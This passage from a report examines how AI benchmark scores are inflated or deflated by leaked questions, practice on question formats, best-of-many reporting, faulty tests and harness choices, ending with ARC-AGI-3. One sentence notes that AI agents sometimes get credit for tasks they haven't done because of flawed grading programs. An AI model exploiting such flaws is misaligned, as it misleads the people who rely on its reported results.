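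To solve this problem, they built a new benchmark of 428 questions in nine subtests, modelled on the Wechsler intelligence tests, and used it to compare models with one another instead of with people. Two of the subtests use the same kind of algebra problem, about balancing scales, but one presents it in words and the other in pictures.

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
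|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| Algebra in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Matrix problems | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Missing parts of pictures | 53% | 63% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' newest results count against their argument that models are built for manipulating language and may not overcome their weakness with images through scaling alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 algebra problems right in both forms, and scores for spotting missing parts, a supposedly stagnant skill, rose by 27 percentage points over the series.

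The benchmark also shows that a test made for AI still has the problem of reference groups. Models already score at or near 100% on several subtests, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect to need new questions and new reference models regularly. Human norms become outdated by a few IQ points per decade, whereas a model that would have led this benchmark in 2024 was far behind by 2026.

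## How much do benchmark scores owe to tuning for the benchmark?

A benchmark score can rise without a matching rise in ability because test questions leak into the training data, or because developers give a model practice on the question type or test many versions and report the best result. These effects vary widely in size. For models from 2024 or earlier with up to 70 billion weights, practice seems to have added about 7 percentage points on one popular benchmark and 19 on another. But the best models of late 2026 get 96% to 98% on simple questions that nobody had published before. Mistakes in the benchmarks push some scores down.

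### Leaked questions

Contamination is hard to avoid because the public web contains benchmark questions, solutions and discussions of both. Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP.

The most that a leak can add follows from the earlier formula for a program with stored answers, with the model's own ability in place of guessing. If a model would get a share a of the questions right without a leak, and it remembers all the answers in the share c that leaked, its score is

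c + (1 − c)a

so the leak adds c(1 − a).

| Score without a leak | Score if 10% of questions leaked | Score if 30% leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 58% |
| 70% | 73% | 79% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 96.5% |

Leaked questions can therefore raise weak models' scores the most. If 10% of a benchmark's questions leak into the training data, a model that would otherwise score 40% can gain up to six points, but one that would score 95% can gain only half a point. The gain is usually smaller because models don't remember everything in their training data.

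Developers can look for leaks by comparing their training data with the benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K and two years of the AIME mathematics contest. The comparison combined three methods. To see how they differ, suppose a benchmark includes this question: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many loaves is that?"

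- Exact-span matching looks for runs of identical words. It finds a copy of the question on a web page but misses a reworded one.
- Near-duplicate retrieval looks for the training items with the most similar text, so it can also find a copy that says "14 loaves".
- Semantic assessment compares meanings. It can find "By noon the bakery had sold a dozen loaves, and after lunch it sold half that number."

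Developers still have to decide how similar a training problem can be to a test problem before they delete it. A problem about a shop that sells 12 bicycles on Monday and half as many on Tuesday has the same solution as the baker problem. One developer might delete it as a leak, and another might keep it as ordinary arithmetic practice.

Outsiders usually can't make this comparison, because companies don't publish their training data. They rely on indirect signs, such as a model doing better on benchmarks that were public when it was trained than on later ones. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites two research groups that found this pattern. The pattern suggests tuning for the older benchmarks, but the newer ones may also be harder. The paper also reports that existing methods for detecting what a model has trained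 on work partially at best.

### Fresh and altered questions

A more direct check is to write new questions, as TrackingAI did, and see whether the score falls. Altering existing questions can keep the new ones about as hard as the old ones. GSM-Symbolic, from 2024, consists of school mathematics problems with the names and numbers changed. Models of the time lost between 1 and 9 percentage points, so stored answers could explain only a small part of their scores.

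Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores more. In the baker's problem, the detail might be that three of the loaves were smaller than usual, which could lead a model to subtract three. Some models lost up to 65 points, while o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, lost 17. This is evidence of fragile reasoning more than of contamination, because a model that had memorized the answer might have ignored the detail.

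Researchers have also reworded questions without changing their meaning. Ananya describes a 2024 experiment in which Erik Arakelyan and colleagues asked six models to decide whether one sentence implied another. For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies that sweat had built up on the man's face, however the second sentence is worded. On material the models had not trained on, rewording the second sentence changed up to 58% of their decisions. That figure may exaggerate the problem, because the team reworded only questions that a model had already got right. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which could easily change when the model answered again.

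An older experiment used the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can tell which of two things a pronoun refers to. A language model called RoBERTa had scored more than 80% on it in some tests. Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the questions, on which people would be expected to do no better than chance. It still got at least 60% right, against 50% for guessing, so the wording contained clues to some of the answers.

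These models are all long out of date. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), presents a newer test of 544 simple questions, some with images, covering 20 basic skills. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam in the front of a picture. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

The questions come in groups of four, each consisting of close variations on one theme. Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models several times and scored the results in different ways. These are the results for the best five:

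| Scoring rule | Result for the top five models |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a single attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Credit for succeeding at least once in several tries | 100% |
| Credit only if every attempt at every question in the group is right | 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8% |

The single-attempt scores are unlikely to come from remembered answers, since the team wrote new questions for the exam. The selection of questions also worked against the models, because Kelly and colleagues kept a theme only if at least one of five models got its original question wrong at least once in four tries. So strong models lost little on fresh questions, at least on easy ones. The exam doesn't measure how much they would lose on a rewritten benchmark of graduate-level science.

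The strict rule reveals inconsistency. If a model got 97% of attempts right and made its mistakes at random, it would get 16 attempts in a row right (four tries at each of four questions) only about 61% of the time. The top models did considerably better than that, so their mistakes were concentrated in certain groups. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were on visual perception. Weaker models were far less consistent, and one scored 80.1 points lower under the strict rule than under the lenient one.

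Models have also made significant progress on these questions over six months, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*. Google is inviting the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong.

### Practice on the question type

A developer can keep every benchmark question out of the training data and still prepare a model for the benchmark by training it on similar questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating. Some developers mix questions and answers into the text that a model first learns from. Others try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. This can have the same effect, but it is less obvious.

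To measure this effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They compared models from before November 2023 with later ones, because developers' reports began to mention these practices at around that time. Models generally do better when developers spend more computing power on training them, so the team allowed for this with the formula

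A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The formula assumes that accuracy stays at the guessing level until log C passes a threshold c, and then rises steadily. The key number is θ, the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power.

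They then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, they were about 600,000 mathematics problems.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' advantage at first | 7 points | 19 points |
| Advantage after equal practice | None detectable | None detectable |
| Average change in a model's rank | 4.8 places | 7.7 places |
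| Largest change in rank | 16 places | 21 places |

The older models improved much more than the newer ones, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar problems. The changes in rank are large for a list of 56 models. Someone who used the original GSM8K ranking to choose a model for further training could easily have chosen the wrong one.

In a separate experiment, the team tuned only some of the older models for the benchmark. These models gained a lead over the other older models that was slightly larger than the newer models' lead had been. It disappeared once the team tuned the remaining older models too.

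To check whether the newer models had simply memorised the benchmarks, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. For example, a question might ask which gas plants absorb from the air. In one format, the researchers give the model only the question and check which of four possible answers it rates as the most likely continuation. In the other, they also give it the four answers, labelled A to D, and it has to choose a letter. A model may link plants to carbon dioxide and still be bad at turning that into "C". Small models in particular tend to choose A too often.

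On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage in the format without letters. When the team rewrote the same questions with letters, newer models had a large advantage, similar to the one on MMLU. Removing the letters from MMLU made the newer models' advantage there disappear. Memorized answers can't easily explain why the advantage depends on the format. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions, not more knowledgeable.

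The result for GSM8K is harder to interpret. Choosing the right letter is clearly a test-specific skill, the T in the additive model. But someone might learn mathematics by solving 600,000 problems, so this practice may have raised the ability that GSM8K is meant to measure. The experiment shows that older models could catch up with fairly little training. It doesn't show that the newer models' mathematical skill was fake, since without further training they would still have been better at school mathematics.

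Unequal practice had also made some older models look worse than they were. The Pythia models, which had probably seen few exam-style questions, scored no better than guessing on both benchmarks at every size. The Qwen 1.5 models, whose developers had included such questions in the training data, looked far better. After equal practice, models from both families did about as well as expected from the computing power used to train them.

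The same adjustment makes the field's progress look slower. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best accuracy for a given amount of computing power had improved since November 2023. When the models had equal practice, the improvement was about one-sixth as large. This comparison leaves out one real gain, which is that newer models trained with the same computing power are often smaller and therefore cheaper to run. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights nearly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion.

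Practice questions also affect when a model's ability appears to jump. Older models scored near the guessing level on MMLU until training reached about 10^22 calculations, after which their scores rose quickly. After the models trained on 64,000 practice questions, their scores began to rise at about 6 × 10^20 calculations, roughly a sixteenth as much. So part of what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge was the model becoming able to handle the question format.

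Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results for 36 chat models and looked at five more benchmarks. But the largest of the main 56 models had 70 billion weights, and none was newer than 2024, so the 7 and 19 points shouldn't be applied to the best models of 2026. Repeating the experiment on those models would be difficult because it requires a way to train each one further and enough practice material to even out the differences, and companies may have huge private collections of such material.

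### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also raise a reported score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose N versions are equally good, with a true score of m, and each measured score contains random error with a standard deviation of σ. The expected value of the best score is

m + σ · d(N)

where d(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve. On the leaderboard described below, σ can be about 11 points, which gives these results:

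| Versions tested | d(N) | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |

On the leaderboard, known in early 2025 as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these contests and found that the site let some companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

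The team also tried this by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A 17-point difference is unremarkable when each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. If the model's true rating is halfway between the two scores, a developer who published only the higher one would overstate the rating by about 8 points.

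They then submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. In chess-style ratings, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of decided votes. The gap is a little more than twice what random error would typically produce, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. If so, choosing it was partly a real improvement, at least for the kinds of request that people make on the site.

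Several members of the team disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The team couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so nobody outside Meta knows how much it gained from testing 27 versions. The 22 points is only the gain one would expect if the versions were equally good.

Private testing also gives a developer more training data, because each version it tests brings in more of the site's questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, keeping the total amount of training fixed, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions. The change helped little on other tasks, which suggests that most of the gain was test-specific skill.

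Meta's high score for Llama 4 came from a version that people could not use. This experimental version, designed to give answers that people prefer, came second on the leaderboard in April 2025, according to Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren*. Meta acknowledged that it was a separate version and had disclosed this in small print. The site had no explicit rule against it.

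Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself. But *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) gives the same account and adds that the released models did poorly on nearly every independent benchmark.

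More votes or more questions would not have fixed these scores. They would only have given a more precise measurement of the wrong model.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its standing

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. The model gets a project's code and a description of the problem, then changes the code. Automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 as an improved version of an earlier one, and developers soon reported scores for nearly every major model.

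In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or the benchmark was flawed.

The audit covered the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, so at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark, or about one problem in six, was faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score at most about 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

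OpenAI also found signs that the solutions had leaked into the training data of several leading models, among them Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, according to Moen (2026) in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed*.

The two problems make each other worse. Suppose the description asks for a function to reject negative numbers, but the tests also require a particular error message that the description never mentions. A good programmer would fail these tests, but a model that had seen the original solution might pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore depend more on memory than on programming. OpenAI concluded that improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

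Moen's claim that this made the scores meaningless goes too far. OpenAI itself says that the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and the faulty tests matter much less when comparing 30% with 70% than when comparing 78% with 81%. The exposure to solutions is more worrying for wide gaps like the first, because nobody has published an estimate of how many points it added.

### Errors that lower scores

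Faulty tests like these lower the scores of capable models, and so do errors in the answer key. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score 95%. A model that scores 99% on such a benchmark must be repeating some of the errors, which suggests it may have seen the answer key. A weaker model loses less, because it would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. A model that gives the true answer to 60% of the questions loses about 3 points.

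The scoring method can also hide ability, as it did for the Pythia models and for GPT-5, which lost marks under Reddy's exact-match rule for explaining its answers. Ananya cites a 2024 study of 11 models in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could affect the models' performance.

Grading errors can also raise a model's score. AI agents sometimes get credit for tasks they haven't done because of flaws in the grading program.

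Contamination mostly helps weaker models, as the earlier table shows, while wrong answers in the answer key lower stronger models' scores more. Both errors make the difference between weak and strong models look smaller than it is, so they don't reliably cancel out.

### Figures that changed after launch

Even with a sound benchmark and an unchanged model, a developer can choose the instructions, the computing budget and the harness (the software around a model during a test). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with many record scores, then revised five of the published figures.

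OpenAI changed its figure for the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back to 4.2%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, had also changed before the launch, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published version.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", by which they meant running a test repeatedly with slightly different instructions, harnesses or computing budgets to get the highest score. The developer is choosing the best of many settings instead of the best of many versions of the model, so the calculation above still applies. However, a reader who sees only the final score can't know N.

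The criticism is reasonable, but the revisions are weak evidence for it. A clerical mistake could also explain why a figure changed and then changed back, and OpenAI ended up with the less flattering hallucination rate. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 published the 99.9% score itself, so that change may have been an update. It also published a score of 62.7% with its own standard harness. The 37.2-point gap between those two scores matters far more than the 1.3-point change between the draft and the final version.

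Astra looked less impressive in independent tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an index, on which Astra scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science presents this as contradicting OpenAI's results, which had Astra 10% to 20% ahead on specialised tests. Both results can be right, because Astra did worse than its predecessor on customer support, scientific programming and long documents, and an average can stay flat when some scores rise and others fall. But a company can make a mixed result look like a general improvement by choosing which benchmarks to highlight.

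Astra seems to hallucinate less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two sets of tests gave very different rates. In OpenAI's own tests, the rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra, a drop of about two-thirds. Artificial Analysis measured a fall from 92% to 51%, a drop of a little under half. A buyer who read only one of these results might expect a false statement in one answer out of 24 or in one out of two, depending on which it was.

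## Can a test be built that resists being optimised for?

Test makers can try to write tasks on which developers' preparation helps as little as possible. The best-known attempt is ARC, a series of puzzles and games that the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. AI systems took about five years to do well on the first version. On the third, released in March 2026, the best score rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, although the 99.9% score depends heavily on the software around the model.

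### Intelligence as efficient learning

ARC began with a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or enough training data. Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In a simplified form, for a system that reaches the required skill on every task:

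intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two programs learn to play a new game equally well, and the difficulty of generalising is 10 for both. The first had 5 units of relevant knowledge and practice, and the second had 50. Dividing difficulty by preparation gives the first program a score of 2 and the second 0.2, while an ordinary benchmark would score them the same. Chollet's full version defines these quantities as lengths of shortest programs, which no general method can calculate, so nobody can work out the exact score for a real model. ARC instead tries to limit how much knowledge and experience can help.

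Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, the critics of IQ tests for machines, had an earlier plan that also relied on program length. A computer would generate the tasks and calculate the difficulty of each from the shortest program that produces it, as in the C-test. In 2010 they extended the idea from sequences to small interactive worlds, which would become harder or easier depending on how the test-taker did. Such a test never runs out of questions and needs no human reference group. But the narrow Perl program had already scored slightly better than people on the C-test, which suggests that a task generator can produce any number of tasks that a few methods can solve. People wrote every ARC task by hand so that each would require a different idea.

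### An ARC-AGI-1 task

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. The test-taker sees usually about three pairs of colored grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and draws the result cell by cell, with two attempts allowed. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors.

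Here is an invented example:

- In one pair, a blue line runs along the bottom edge and red squares are scattered above it. In the second grid, the squares have dropped onto the line.
- In another pair, the line is at the top, and the squares have risen to meet it.
- In the last pair, the line is on the left, and the squares have moved left.

The new grid has its blue line on the right. Someone who decided that "squares fall" will get this wrong, because the rule is that squares move towards the line.

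The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry, which children usually acquire before the age of four. Each task has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. The tasks have no answer options that could give the solution away, as RAVEN's did. The foundation keeps the tasks used for official scoring private. Two people who tried these private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

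These defences worked quite well at first. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved only about 20% of the private tasks, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples, so its score owed little to learning. Language models that answered without first writing out their reasoning also did badly.

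Scores rose sharply in 2024. The best contest entries used test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights using a task's examples before answering. One of these entries reached 53.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made large gains. The foundation regards these results as signs of a real new ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

### How practice weakened the first two versions

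ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. In 2026 the foundation reported a weakness in both versions. A developer can prepare for private puzzles without seeing any of them:

1. Ask a model to write new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. Have a model solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically.
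4. Train the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, and repeat.

Once a model has trained on millions of such puzzles, most private tasks will resemble one of them, because the private tasks came from the same source as the public ones, as in a classic benchmark. The foundation concluded that its private tasks would have to differ from anything it published.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this kind of practice has affected the scores of leading models, whether or not developers intended it. Its main evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as lists of numbers, and its instructions did not mention ARC or colors. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is how ARC displays those numbers. A model that knew the ten colors but not which number each one stood for would guess both correctly about one time in 90.

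The color code is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, which is unsurprising because hundreds of ARC puzzles are public and exist to teach the format. The color code doesn't show that Google generated practice puzzles, that any private task leaked, or that Gemini's score would have been lower without this material. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped. A more informative experiment would disguise the format, for instance by replacing the numbers with unfamiliar symbols, and test whether the score fell. Lewis and Mitchell did something similar when they reordered the alphabet for letter-string problems.

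Small specialised networks provide better evidence that practice can produce a high score. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, tiny by current standards, that learned only from ARC data. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles in about four hours of training and testing on one processor. It can't do anything except solve such puzzles, and it solved only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

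CompressARC, another small system, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 weights and starts from scratch on every puzzle, learning from that puzzle's grids alone. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. Cognizant's network scored much higher, but CompressARC achieved more relative to its experience, which counts as more intelligent under Chollet's definition but isn't reflected in the percentage of puzzles solved.

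AI systems can now score highly on ARC-AGI-2 too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private set, and that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

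### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, notice that it stops at walls, and eventually learn that the level ends when the block covers a matching shape. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

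The designers ruled out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and checked that random play would almost never complete a level. They also used program length to check that each game was new. If two games each need a 400-line program to solve them, and a single 400-line program can solve both, the games are too similar.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. These are fairly easy and only demonstrate the format. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different, so practising on the public games helps less than it did for the earlier versions.

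The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is true in that sense, but it doesn't mean a typical person can solve every game.

### Counting moves

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. In the version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper dated April 2026, the formula is

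S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Model's actions | h/a | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

Squaring the ratio means that a model that tries everything at random earns almost no score. The case in the last row doesn't occur in official tests, because the foundation stops a model at about five times the human number of actions to save money.

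Later levels count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in a five-level game. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that completes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The score is therefore not the percentage of games solved, and a model can score low because it solves the games slowly.

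The scoring became more generous soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rules, under which h came from the second-best of ten people and no level could earn more than 100%. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person took 14, a model that took 14 would have scored 51% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

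The revised cap lets a model earn extra credit for beating people on a level. No game can score above 100% overall, so the extra credit can only make up for slower levels, but this means a model can get a perfect score without matching people on every level. The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, which gives 132%. In a five-level game, a model that earned the maximum on the first four levels could take about 1.2 times the human number of actions on the last level and still get full marks if the maximum is 115%, or about 1.7 times if it is 132%.

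The score also depends only on actions, so a model can reason for an hour between moves without penalty. The formula doesn't adjust for what the model practised before the test, and the only protection against such practice is the novelty of the private games.

### Harnesses built for the games

Public games are easy to beat with preparation. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves, much like Block's lookup table.

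A subtler way to prepare for a test is to work on the harness. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model write short programs to search its record of earlier moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it and 0% without it on a variant of the game TR87, but 0% both with and without it on another game, BP35. The foundation concluded that a harness that works on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, and that the model could evidently read the grids well enough.

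The conclusion that the harness does not carry over to unfamiliar games is less certain than it sounds. The paper lists the three games the researchers worked with, and TR87 is not among them. If they had not seen TR87, the harness did carry over to at least one new game, so transfer was inconsistent rather than absent.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a score of about 99% with a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this harness and 13.33% without it. The results cover only the public games, and the team ran the test themselves. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, so part of the score comes from choosing the better of two runs.

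### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows scores on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026. A standard harness gives every model the same conditions. The right-hand column shows scores from tests where the software also preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Below 1% | |
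| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The May result comes from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the July results come from its *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal.

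The harness matters so much because it determines how much of its earlier reasoning Astra can use. The standard harness kept only the notes Astra chose to carry forward and discarded the rest of its reasoning. This is roughly like playing an unfamiliar game and forgetting everything after each move except what you wrote down. The other harness, called a provider adapter, preserves the reasoning and summarises older parts when the conversation becomes too long.

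The adapter also cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $19,000, because a model that can reuse earlier work needs less computing. It made the choice of reasoning effort matter less too. Across four effort settings from medium to maximum, Astra scored between 38.6% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 98.4% and 99.9% with the adapter. Reporting the best setting instead of the average of the four therefore added almost nine points to the standard score but only about one to the adapter score. The change from 98.6% to 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement may also have a harmless explanation, since those are Astra's adapter scores at maximum and high effort respectively.

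### What makes a harness fair?

The dispute began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI objected that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technical setup around it, and that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI turned on two ordinary settings of its own service, one to retain reasoning and one to summarise old context, the model scored 38.3%. Another complaint was that the official test used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models, which lacked features that Anthropic's connection already provided. If so, the comparison with Opus 5 was unfair even though the two models nominally had the same setup.

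ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then proposed banning any harness that is "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. He would allow general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. He admitted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but would accept this as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

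This seems a sensible place to draw the line. Retaining a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and someone using the model for long tasks would probably want the feature switched on. The Duke harness, in contrast, came from people who had studied some of the games. But the rule covers only the harness, so a company can still train the model itself on thousands of similar games, and outsiders would have trouble finding out.

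The rule also departs from the foundation's earlier position. In April it planned to publish official scores without any harness, because it thought a generally intelligent system would not need outside help. But it expected the best general ideas from harnesses to eventually become part of the models. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique, and companies later built it into models such as o1.

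The table shows that both the harness and the model made a large difference to Astra's score, although Constantin's headline attributes it to the harness and not to the model. With reasoning preserved, Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, and with the standard harness Astra led Sol by 55 points. The choice of harness also matters for rankings, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with the adapter.

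### Progress, but not proof of general intelligence

Astra's result is good evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar games. ARC Prize ran the test on private games and found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Across all levels, Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Blind search can't explain that, because it wastes moves. ARC Prize also saw Astra write down the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own and use them to plan. Marcus, a sceptic about language models who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

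Neither ARC Prize nor Marcus calls it proof of general intelligence. ASCII.jp reports ARC Prize's reason, which is that ARC-AGI-3 is a limited test in closed environments, and a model can reach the top score without being generally intelligent. Marcus expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and thinks the key question is how robust Astra's new ability is.

Specialised systems support this caution. According to Faisal, the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry in the foundation's 2026 contest scored 72.56%, higher than Astra's score with the standard harness. The contest uses a different set of private games, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But teams built their entries for ARC-AGI-3, and these entries can do well on it without Astra's other abilities.

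Astra also looks less efficient when cost is included. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games in the set once. The foundation paid people in its tests $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or roughly $20 per game. Astra was also trained on most of the public internet, far more text than any person has read. Under Chollet's definition, prior knowledge and experience should lower the result, but the ARC-AGI-3 formula leaves them out.

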